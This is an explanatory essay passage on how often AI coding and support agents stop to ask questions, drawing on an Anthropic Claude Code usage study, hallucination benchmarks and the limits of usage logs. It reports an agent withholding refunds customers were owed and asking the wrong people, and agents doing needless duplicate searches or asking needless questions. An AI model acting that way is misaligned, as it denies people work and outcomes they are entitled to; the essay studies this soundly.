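Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but their interruptions rose more slowly with complexity than the agent's questions did.

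The study found that Claude Code stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it does so twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Some accounts misreport these findings. For example, the blogger ai-agent-economy wrote in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that Claude Code stops for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it.

Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Experienced users were also about twice as likely to let the agent act without their approval at each step. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and interrupting it.

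The study also grouped the most common reasons for stops on each side.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
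| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About 46% of the agent's stops were for missing information, if that includes diagnostics, vague requests and access. In most of the others, the agent stopped to get a preference or permission. Nearly a third of users' interruptions, or roughly 2% to 3% of all turns, supplied context or corrected the agent. In some of these cases, the agent probably needed information and didn't ask for it. The true rate of such misses could be higher than 2% to 3%, because users don't notice every mistake, or lower, because some corrections concern things no agent could have known to ask about.

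Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. A simpler possible explanation is that complex tasks involve more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of decisions would ask more often. Features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing any files, may add to the effect. Claude itself classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying conversations.

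The pattern was different in products that other companies build on Claude, where people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. They also cover more than questions from the agent, since a person may simply approve each step. Even so, harder work doesn't always bring more human involvement. About 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, which suggests that a check limited to those would rarely interrupt people.

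### When instructions cause the stop

An agent may also stop because its instructions require it to. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of customer support in which testers planted faults in the instructions. In one case, the instructions said to refund every customer who qualified but never to refund without escalating. Opus 5.5 withheld four refunds that customers were owed while it asked them to confirm. It asked the wrong people, because customers can't settle a conflict between two company rules.

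Other planted instructions led to needless work. When told to verify everything twice, Opus 5 looked up the order a second time for every refund. When told to be as thorough as possible, it made dozens of unnecessary searches. A company that counted these stops and searches as signs of self-doubt would be measuring the effect of its own instructions.

### Admitting ignorance and doing agent work

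Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions without letting them look anything up. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully right, including refusals and partial answers. In the latest results, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68% of questions correctly.

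The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the published figures allow a fuller comparison of two leading models. Most of the numbers below are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

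Fable 5.1 knew more than Carbon but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Which model would do better with a search engine depends on what triggers the search. Suppose each model searched only when it would otherwise fail to give a full answer, and search fixed 60% of those cases, as in the earlier worked example. Carbon would then get about 81% right and Fable 5.1 74%. If both searched on every question, and search also turned 10% of right answers into wrong ones, Fable 5.1 would get 80% right and Carbon 78%. A low hallucination rate therefore helps most when the model searches only if it is unsure.

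A model can also get a low hallucination rate by refusing nearly every question, so a low rate doesn't show that it would make a good agent. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

Scores on agent tasks don't follow the hallucination rate closely. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it first on GDPval-AA, which tests agents on realistic office work. A comment on Hacker News quoted a hallucination rate of 48% for Fable 5 and 36% for Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model from the same company. A forum comment is a weak source, and two models can't establish a trend, but these figures don't fit the idea that better agents guess less.

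The leaderboard results alone give no good evidence that a link remains after controlling for general ability. To test for one, researchers would have to compare many models that have about the same amount of knowledge but differ in how often they guess, and give them all the same tools. Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index would be an unsuitable measure of ability because it has some correlation built in. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 5% of the index comes from the hallucination rate itself and another 10% from accuracy on the same questions. AgentAbstain did not settle the similar question of whether stopping is separate from task skill.

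### The outcome that a log can't record

As with the tool-call logs discussed earlier, even complete usage data would not show whether asking for help was worthwhile. Suppose a coding agent asks a question in 100 of 1,000 tasks. It completes 70 of those 100, and 810 of the 900 where it asks nothing. Its success rate is lower when it asks (70% against 90%), but it probably asks on harder tasks. The effect of asking depends on how many of the 100 tasks it would have completed without asking, which the log does not record. If it would have completed 50, asking led to 20 more completed tasks. If it would have completed 80, asking led to 10 fewer.

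Comparing tasks of similar complexity removes only part of this problem. An agent often asks because of something the logs don't record, such as a preference the user never mentioned. Questions and interruptions also affect each other. When an agent stops to ask, its turn ends and the user can't interrupt it, so an agent that asked less might be interrupted more.

Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could have produced both changes. In customer support, if a company's AI agent handles 80% of conversations without a human, that share may include customers who gave up as well as those who got what they needed.

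An operator can learn more by randomly varying the agent's behaviour. The reminder tests come close, but they measure the effect of a reminder, which may prompt an earlier call as well as an extra one. For software, an operator could copy the project when the agent asks a question, continue one copy with the agent's best guess and the other with the user's answer, then run the same tests on both. An airline can't cancel the same booking in two ways, but it could randomly choose whether its agent asks before a harmless step, such as holding a seat for ten minutes, and compare how the two groups of travellers fare.
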